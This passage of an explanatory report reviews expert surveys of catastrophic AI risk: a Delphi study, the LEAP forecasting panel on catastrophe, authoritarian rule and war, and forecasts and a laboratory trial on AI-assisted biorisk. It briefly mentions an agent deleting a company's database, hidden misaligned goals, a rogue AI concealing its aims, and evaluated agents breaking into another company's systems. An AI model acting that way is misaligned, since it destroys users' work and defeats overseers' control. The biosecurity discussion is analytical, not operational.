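A lack of precedent can't fully explain the disagreement, though. By the rough estimate above, experts disagreed about weapons and cyberattacks at least as much as about dangerous capabilities, even though cyberattacks are common and companies have counted their losses for years. This may be partly because the category also includes biological and nuclear weapons, and partly because of the confusion over whether existing losses already count, which more data on cybercrime wouldn't settle.

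Experts disagreed about whether AI can pursue its own goals, as well as how likely this is. One extrapolated from measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and expected that by 2030 they would handle work that takes a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. That expert thought misalignment would probably arise and go unnoticed at first, and that a misaligned system with such skills could attack critical infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from human values built into the model. Another panellist considered this view of goals too narrow. If a coding agent deletes a company's database while following a list of steps it wrote for itself, it has acted on an aim that conflicts with its user's, regardless of what happens inside it.

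### Revision between rounds

Saeri and colleagues publish no figures for how far ratings moved between rounds, which could have provided good evidence on whether reading other people's reasons brings experts closer together. They set a test of consensus only for questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, because they thought standard tests were unsuitable for answers spread over five levels of severity.

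The comments show that some experts changed their minds. One raised their scores for competitive dynamics after others argued that a race could cause a catastrophe by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety. Another moved schools and universities from "minimally" to "highly" vulnerable to failures involving several AI systems. Other panellists stood by their earlier ratings. One still thought regulators had little responsibility for fraud, comparing them to judges, who aren't responsible for the crimes they try. The researchers chose these comments to illustrate a range of reasons, so the comments can't show whether changing or keeping a rating was more common.

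The survey form carried each expert's earlier answers into the next round, so even in a full set of before-and-after figures, experts who didn't reconsider would look the same as those who had rejected the other side's arguments.

Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements that evidence could settle from those that depend on values. They treat vulnerability as mostly factual, because researchers can find out who is exposed to a risk. Responsibility is mostly a matter of values, because data can't determine how much blame a cloud provider deserves for what its customers' AI agents do.

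Severity seems to belong partly in both groups, though they don't place it in either. It involves a factual question about how capable AI will be in 2030 and a values question about how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship. The experts didn't answer the values question themselves, because the scale put both outcomes at the same level. Many of the comments concern a third kind of disagreement, about what the words mean, which should be the easiest to reduce because a more precise question would remove much of it.

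### Whether the percentages are too high

Some of the results are hard to believe as forecasts. Under business as usual, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and the experts were never asked for a combined probability. That probability could be far lower than 85%, but if the panel's mean estimates are right, it can't be below 21.5%, the estimate for dangerous capabilities alone.

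Even the lowest estimates were surprisingly high. With mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 was still at least 5% for every risk, including exposure to toxic content such as hate speech. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in five years, but still gave it a small probability. The form had experts divide 100 points among five boxes, and leaving a few points in the worst box can feel like ordinary caution. But a few points is a large probability for a catastrophe, and the form made it awkward to enter one in ten thousand.

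The panel's makeup probably also raised the figures. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalist forecasters wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, but they accept that the specialists' probabilities may be less calibrated. They cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

The main defence of the figures is that the threshold for a catastrophe was low. LEAP's forecasters gave far smaller probabilities, but for a catastrophe that kills about 800 times as many people. Losses of $100 billion over five years are also much easier to imagine than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That is a loose standard, since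 2% and 20% would count as agreement.

They also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, and say they use 10% only as a convenient point of comparison, since small changes to the scale could move some risks above or below it. This answers the charge of false precision, but it is hard to reconcile with how they use the figures elsewhere. In the paper they argue that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their summary for the public, changes "many" to "most established". In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, compares the results with the risks that regulators accept in nuclear power and aviation. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, describes the results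 as far above standard tolerability thresholds.

Engineers who apply such thresholds to a dam or a reactor estimate how often it will fail from inspections, physical models and records of past accidents. A panel's uncalibrated beliefs lack that basis, so they can't show on their own that AI exceeds the same threshold. Still, the argument could hold even if 21% were ten times too high. A 2.1% chance over five years is about one in 240 each year, and a nuclear regulator would surely refuse to license a plant with that chance of killing a million people. The comparison with a reactor is much weaker if the most likely catastrophe is instead $100 billion in losses from fraud and cyberattacks spread across the world economy, and the panel's answers don't show which of the two its members thought more likely.

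## The LEAP panel: catastrophe, war and authoritarian rule

The Delphi scale put a permanent dictatorship and a million deaths at the same level of harm. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has separate questions on mass death and authoritarian rule. Its forecasters are also asked to suppose that AI progresses slowly or rapidly, which helps show how much their estimates depend on the speed they expect.

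### Who answers

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers. The panel answers a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. Waves in 2026 covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, AI research, timelines and, in Wave 9, catastrophic risk.

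The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute weights the public group's answers to match the national population, but this can't correct for the group's greater interest in forecasting.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its medians is better evidence that experts changed their minds than a change between two AI Impacts surveys, which drew new samples. Murphy and colleagues also found that, across all the questions they analysed, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

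### Catastrophe at two speeds

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, meaning the loss of over a tenth of humanity within five years. It made separate estimates for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only an assistant, and rapid progress, where AI in 2030 matches or surpasses the best people.

The experts also gave estimates without assuming either speed, which appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Their medians were:

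| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If progress could only be slow or rapid, a forecaster who held all three estimates for 2100 would have to put the chance of rapid progress at about 38%. The estimates for 2030 and 2050 imply about 25%. These percentages are rough because progress could also fall between the two scenarios, and medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent in the way one person's answers should be.

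LEAP had trouble measuring this probability directly. An early question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, and the institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of each scenario. The two can differ a lot. Someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance, but expected nearly everyone to agree afterwards on which scenario had occurred, could reasonably predict that only 5% of the panel would choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

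### How much the expected pace can explain

One explanation for the gap between worried and unworried forecasters is that they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Wave 9 tested this by asking experts and superforecasters to assume the same pace. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe, without the quartiles or the superforecasters' figures, so it doesn't show how far the gap shrinks.

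The experts' medians limit how much of the disagreement the pace of AI progress could explain. Anyone who accepts 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and expects something between the two scenarios, should give an overall estimate between 2% and 10%, so two such people can differ by at most a factor of five. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended about 167-fold apart on existential catastrophe and 32-fold apart on AI killing more than 60% of humanity. Differences over speed could explain gaps that large only if speed mattered much more for those outcomes than for the death of 10% of humanity. Otherwise, the groups must also have disagreed about how dangerous very capable AI would be once it existed.

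It isn't clear that superforecasters and experts expect AI to develop at very different speeds. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an investment newsletter article, describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public about three scenarios for 2030. The 38 superforecasters leaned further towards slow progress than the AI specialists did. But on LEAP's question about artificial general intelligence, the superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier than the experts', at 2047 rather than 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

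Both groups may underestimate how fast AI will progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute judges from recent benchmark results that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. If experts accepted this and became certain of the rapid scenario, but kept their other views, their median estimate for 2100 would roughly double, from 5% to 10%.

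The fivefold difference between the scenarios also doesn't mean that speeding up AI would multiply the risk by five. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains, conditional forecasts don't isolate cause and effect. Rapid progress by 2030 is more likely if companies are racing and governments leave them alone, so some of the extra risk in that scenario could come from the race and would remain even if the technology turned out to be harder to build. But optimists and pessimists among Wave 9's forecasters did agree on a causal reason for the extra risk, which is that faster progress leaves society and its institutions less time to adapt.

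### From a serious accident to a catastrophe

Superforecasters were less sceptical than experts on at least one question. They gave a median 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. This implies an overall chance by 2035 of roughly 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

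They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next. Fewer pointed to transport accidents or to people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Any event that killed a tenth of humanity would also pass the lower threshold of 50 deaths. The experts put the chance of the catastrophe at 2% and of the smaller event at 62%. If AI does cause a disaster with 50 deaths, the typical expert would therefore put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at about 3% (2% divided by 62%).

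Some forecasters expected harm to stop short of catastrophe because smaller disasters would serve as warnings, and governments would impose protective rules before a disaster could kill 10% of humanity. This argument is more convincing for some dangers than others. If AI errors cause a series of blackouts, each one gives operators a chance to fix the system before the next. An engineered virus might give no such chance, because the first successful attack could kill millions. A rogue AI that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would also give little warning. Someone who mainly fears those two dangers therefore has less reason to find the experts' 3% reassuring.

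The Delphi panel's percentages also look high next to LEAP's answers on timing. LEAP's experts gave at most a one in four chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi panel gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was far higher. This may be partly because some Delphi panellists added up the losses from many separate incidents, while LEAP asked about a single event.

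LEAP also asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. Under rapid progress, the experts' median estimate for 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. These medians imply a risk of around 5% from everything other than AI in both scenarios, although subtracting one median from another is imprecise. If experts expected very capable AI to prevent many wars or natural pandemics, the non-AI risk should have been noticeably lower under rapid progress than under slow progress.

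### Authoritarian rule

LEAP measures democratic decline with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which sorts countries into full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes and authoritarian regimes. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are currently rated authoritarian. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay at about two through 2040.

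Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it would reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. The other eight countries are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. These are the democracies with the largest economies, though the institute calls them the world's eight largest democracies. By population, Indonesia and Brazil are larger than all of them except India and the United States.

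A one in four chance that two of these eight countries become authoritarian within fourteen years is high. If the countries had equal and independent chances, each one's chance would have to be about 12%. The average could be as low as about 7% if AI weakened several democracies at once, for example because their governments bought the same surveillance systems. Even then, the typical expert would be giving a country such as Canada or Germany a substantial chance of losing its democracy, or giving a few of the others a much larger one.

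Panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of political outcomes, and that most of the added possibilities would be less democratic. A government that wants to stay in power illegally normally needs soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out its orders, and some of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that check. But elections, courts and federal systems give several places to resist to opponents, who could also use AI, for instance to expose corruption. Rich democracies have also rarely collapsed, though that record is a weaker guide to the future if governments no longer need large numbers of people to cooperate.

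The index would also miss some forms of concentrated power. The Delphi panel's 18% for power centralisation covered private companies as well as governments. A company that controlled the most capable AI systems might have enormous influence over elected leaders while its country still held free elections and scored well on the index. A country could also slip from a flawed democracy to a hybrid regime, with rigged elections and harassed journalists, without adding to LEAP's count.

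### Government control of AI

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict a company's initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

Forecasters who expected this early thought AI was already dangerous enough. They pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, and to enforcement powers in the EU's AI Act that were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected it later saw Anthropic's decision as a reason for governments to hold back, because governments have less need to act when a company restrains itself. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product and seldom block it before release.

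Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both, so the order didn't count as a restricted release under LEAP's rules. The question therefore covers only part of what governments might do. A state can treat a powerful model as a danger to the public, a strategic asset to keep from rivals, or both. Blocking a dangerous release might reduce the risk of an accident, while keeping a model from foreigners might convince other states to build their own quickly.

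### War and arms racing

The published highlights of Wave 9 don't include a probability of war between major powers. Other surveys have asked about war, but without linking it to AI. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council surveyed 447 geostrategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries, and 40% foresaw another world war within ten years (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026, *Welcome to 2036*). Concern about a conflict over Taiwan had risen since the previous survey.

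That result doesn't mean the respondents put the chance of a world war at 40%. If they had all put it at 45%, all of them could have answered that they didn't expect one. The survey also doesn't show how much of the danger they attributed to AI. About half of the respondents were American and roughly three quarters were over 50, so the sample is far from representative of the world's specialists.

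Even a world war might not meet LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then alive, well below the 10% that LEAP requires. A forecaster could therefore think an AI-driven war between China and the United States fairly likely and still give a low probability of catastrophe, if they expected both sides to avoid large-scale use of nuclear or biological weapons. A reader of *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, an online post that estimates the chances of several kinds of disaster, called a third world war "a big wild card" and asked whether anyone had tried to estimate how bad it would be.

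The argument that AI makes such a war more likely starts with the race to develop AI. Harvard's Belfer Center quotes Donald Trump's promise to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI and Xi Jinping's call for complete self-reliance in the technology. It also cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion. The leading powers may be closely matched. In the Atlantic Council survey, 47% of respondents expected the United States to be the top power in technological innovation by 2036, and 44% expected China to be.

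A race to develop AI would probably lead a government to attack only if it believed that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage and that waiting would be worse than fighting. If a state learned that a rival was a year away from AI that could disable its nuclear forces, it would have a reason to sabotage the project or strike first. The rival, expecting this, would have a reason to hide its progress and hurry.

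Several steps in this chain could fail. A lead in AI might be hard for outsiders to see, or might erode within months as others copied the methods, so that no government ever faced a clear deadline. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles might remain hard to find even with much better AI, so the weaker side could still retaliate. Better intelligence could also make war less likely by correcting a government's mistaken belief that an attack was coming. People who expect AI to bring a sudden and decisive military advantage therefore have much more reason to fear a preventive war than people who expect gradual progress that rivals can match.

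AI could also contribute to a war that no government planned. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI systems entering cyber operations, military decision-making and other areas that affect nuclear stability, and changing how dangers spread between them. For example, a false alarm from a warning system becomes more dangerous if software has also led commanders to expect less time to respond. But software that checks an alarm against more sources of data could catch an error that a tired officer would miss.

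Secrecy makes this danger difficult to forecast. For the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters estimated how likely the United States or China was to add an artificial neural network to its nuclear command systems before 2028. Information made public as late as 2038 can settle the question, so the forecasters may not learn whether they were right until a decade after the deadline.

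History is of limited help. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest parallel, because several powerful technologies then forced governments to rethink the security order. This took governments and technical experts decades, and the paper attributes the world's survival of several close calls to luck as well as to their efforts. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. One person may see decades without nuclear war as a sign that deterrence works, while another sees a series of near misses that could easily have ended in nuclear war.

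It is also unclear whose forecasts of war deserve more trust. *Long range subjective probability* examines geopolitical forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Their advantage would also have disappeared if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022. A group's good record over decades can therefore depend partly on a rare disaster not having happened, which seriously limits the record's use in judging that group's forecasts of such disasters.

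### Changes since the survey

Wave 9 closed a month before the July 2026 incidents, in which AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into another company's systems, so the Wave 9 medians can't reflect those incidents. The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI. On 11 September, it was still using the Wave 9 figures to represent experts' views on catastrophe.

LEAP had already recorded one change in Wave 8, whose results appeared on 2 June. The institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's overall effect on society, and experts expected a larger effect than they had nine months earlier. That effect could be good or bad, so the change isn't evidence that they had become more worried about catastrophe.

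The Forecasting Research Institute has since begun publishing forecasts from AI models. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a weekly process in which four leading models search the web, read sources and give probabilities with short explanations. On 10 September, their median forecast for an AI-caused global catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times those of LEAP's experts. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

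These higher figures come from different forecasters, so they don't show that the risk rose over the summer. They also aren't fully independent of the panel, since a model that searches the web for expert opinion may well find LEAP's own results. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions that run to 2100. Weekly forecasts could eventually show how estimates respond to particular incidents. But the institute always uses the highest-scoring models available, so a sudden change in the median could come from a new model in the group.

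## AI-enabled pandemics: a disagreement that experiments can reach

LEAP's catastrophe question covers every way AI could kill a tenth of humanity, and the Delphi study put engineered viruses in the same category as cyberattacks. Neither shows how likely experts think an AI-enabled pandemic is. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, almost all the AI industry leaders its reporters question in private say a fast-spreading pathogen is the risk that worries them most.

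Biosecurity specialists are more divided. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, interviews with more than a dozen of them, reports no consensus on how AI will affect their field. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the non-profit Center for AI Safety says that a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident" could happen within a year. Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis, reports that the Stanford biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have so far had a relatively limited effect on the risk.

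Part of this dispute is whether untrained people could carry out certain laboratory tasks with AI's help. Researchers can test this by giving them access to a laboratory and an AI system.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI systems behind chatbots.) The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity researchers from think tanks, and 27 of them knew both biosecurity and laboratory work.

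The panel estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The death toll in LEAP's definition of a global catastrophe is about 8,000 times as high. The epidemic in the panel's forecast didn't have to involve AI, so their view of AI's contribution comes from how their estimates changed when they assumed that AI had reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

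| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about capabilities. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3% from 2028 to 2100, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 20%. At 1.5%, it would be about 67%.

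A good test score raised the median slightly more than half of non-experts being able to make a virus did, which is odd because the latter seems much more direct evidence of danger. The difference may mean little, since there were only 46 experts and many of them probably answered in round numbers.

The study's chart gives a 95% interval around each median but, like the Delphi panel's intervals, these don't show how widely individual experts disagreed. A later survey by the same institute, described by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, gives a better idea. In it, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter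 of the forecasters answered 0.005% or less and another quarter 1% or more.

Those two figures differ by a factor of 200. Older forecasts also differed widely. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the median biosecurity expert gave a 10.25% chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity by 2100, a higher estimate than about nine in ten superforecasters gave.

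### A test result that came five years early

The troubleshooting test in the 2025 study was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in difficult virology experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test.

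Most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't match the best of five teams of virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the test, then made the comparison and found that o3 had matched that team by April 2025.

If the experts' conditional forecasts were a good guide to how they would react, this result should have moved their estimates for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* announced the forecasts and the test result together, and it contains no estimates collected after the panel learned the result.

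The survey of 77 forecasters comes closest to repeating the earlier study. It took place at least four months after o3's result, yet its median was still 0.3%. Parry and colleagues don't say how many of the 77 took part in both, so this may reflect a change in who was surveyed. Forecasters may also have found a high test score less alarming once an AI system had achieved it and no attack had followed.

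### Where experts disagree about an attack

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, breaks the danger from lone attackers and very small groups into parts. In simplified form, the yearly chance of an epidemic is roughly:

people with some relevant education × share able to make a virus × share nobody would stop × share who would try × share of attacks that start an epidemic

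Multiplying this by a sixth number, the deaths an epidemic would cause, gives the expected harm. So if two people differ by a factor of 100 on the number of willing attackers and agree on everything else, their estimates of the overall risk will also differ by a factor of 100.

Righetti puts the current risk from such attackers at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. The estimate rises to 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%, in the main AI scenario. In that scenario, chatbots help with planning and teach laboratory skills well enough for another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave similar medians, 0.1% and 0.6%.

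Much of the disagreement is about whether would-be attackers lack knowledge or practical skill. An AI system can explain a procedure and suggest why it failed, but a beginner may still contaminate the sample. Biologists call skill gained through practice "tacit knowledge", and many have seen it as a barrier that written instructions can't remove.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio questions this in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, suggesting that some of this knowledge only seems tacit because people need years of experience to keep so many scattered facts in mind, whereas an AI system does not. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

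Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more concerned about sophisticated attackers than about beginners. At a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), some participants emphasised that chatbots make biological knowledge available to more people. Others focused on specialised biological design tools, which could let skilled scientists do more. Someone who mainly fears a trained scientist with such a tool will learn little from an experiment on beginners with chatbots.

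Experts also disagree about how well safeguards work. The 2025 panel thought model safeguards and DNA screening together would remove about nine tenths of the extra risk from AI that helps non-experts make influenza. But that estimate assumed that governments would require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders, and would require the most capable models to be proprietary so that developers could control access to them.

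AI companies block suspicious requests and vet some users, but anyone can download an open model and adapt it in private. When Transformer's article appeared in February 2026, no American rule required DNA suppliers to screen their orders. The United States has since introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which received "tempered praise from biosecurity experts", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists consider the existing precautions sufficient. But the research organisation RAND warns in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that no single safeguard is enough.

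Researchers can test safeguards by trying to get past them. Transformer describes an evaluation in which Anthropic checked whether AI models could design DNA orders that escaped screening and still worked. None could reliably design orders that did both.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on practical skill comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors.

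The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, but staff gave them only goals and no scientific instruction.

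Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that simulated making a virus from its genetic code. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
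| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last of these differences was statistically significant. So few people finished the sequence that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rate they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

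After the trial, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model to estimate how much AI helps. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might make success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

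### How each side reads the result

People who doubt that chatbots add much to the risk can point out that about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though the conditions favoured success. The novices had equipment, materials and weeks of paid time, and the AI models would answer dangerous questions. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain supplies without attracting attention and carry out the steps as one project, none of which the trial required.

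Over the eight weeks, the AI group also became less convinced that AI was helping, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task. These results support the earlier finding in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that studies of the danger were often speculative or used immature methods. They also weaken the case for treating a high score on a virology test as a sign that beginners can now make viruses.

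People who are more worried can point out that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages Hong and colleagues tracked, and finished the cell task about six days sooner. Someone with months to work might turn that advantage into success. The cell task was also supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group completed it without a teacher.

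Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested the wrong materials for the DNA task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that poor advice, as well as a lack of hands-on skill, had held the participants back. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date. But even with better answers, beginners might still ask the wrong questions or carry out the instructions badly, and it would take another trial to find out.

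Both readings fit the data, because an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no benefit and a large one. The interval is evidence against the view that AI had already made novices five or ten times as capable in the laboratory by mid-2025.

### How the result changed forecasts

The 77 forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had predicted the trial's outcome before seeing it. Their median predictions for the core sequence were too high for both groups of novices:

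| Forecasters | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they knew the most about the work. There were only 17 of them, so this could be chance. In the earlier study, most participants expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did. In this study, most forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory. The same person could make both mistakes, so it would be too simple to say that experts generally underestimate or overestimate AI.

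Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's predictions. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also report that the forecasts moved into a notably narrower range. These changes can't all be attributed to the trial, since some forecasters may also have moved towards the group's view.

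The forecasters also said how future results would change their estimates. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core sequence, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all expected to raise their estimates if novices did better.

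This dispute is unusually tractable because experts who start far apart agree on which direction a result should move them, and a laboratory can produce that result in eight weeks. They have also made predictions that a repeat of the experiment could prove wrong. The median forecaster expected 7% of an AI-assisted group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Sceptics would find it hard to dismiss a result of 30% next year, and people who blame the first result on bad advice would find it hard to explain another 5% with much better models.

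Even if experts agreed about laboratory skill, much of the gap would remain. Among the 15 people who predicted the trial most accurately, the middle half of estimates for outbreak risk originally ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. A fivefold benefit from AI would only roughly double the median forecaster's estimate. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and trained attackers, or if very few of the newly capable novices would want to start an epidemic.

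### How many people would try

No trial can measure how many people would want to start an epidemic if they could, and there are few past attacks to study. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of the recipients has attacked anyone with a pathogen.

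Sceptics take the rarity of attacks as evidence that people with the skill rarely have the wish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, finds it more worrying, because he fears that many people already have the wish and lack only the skill, which AI could give them. Scientists' good behaviour is weak evidence of how those people would act, because years of training may filter out impulsive people and give the rest a career to lose.

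Even if the newly capable people were just like scientists, the record would fit a wide range of attempt rates. If 100,000 people have had the skill to start an epidemic for 25 years and none has tried, that is 2.5 million person-years without an attempt. By a standard statistical rule, the highest yearly rate that comfortably fits this record is about 3 divided by 2.5 million, or 1.2 attempts per million capable people. If AI gave ten million people the skill, that rate would mean 12 attempts a year. A rate a hundred times lower would also fit the record, and would mean about one attempt every eight years.

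Righetti therefore has to rely on judgement for this part of the model. The baseline estimate is that about 0.3 in a million capable biology PhDs would try in a given year, and that the rate among science graduates is a tenth of that. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the graduates' rate but leaves the PhDs' rate unchanged. No laboratory result could confirm this assumption, which doubles the graduates' contribution to the risk.

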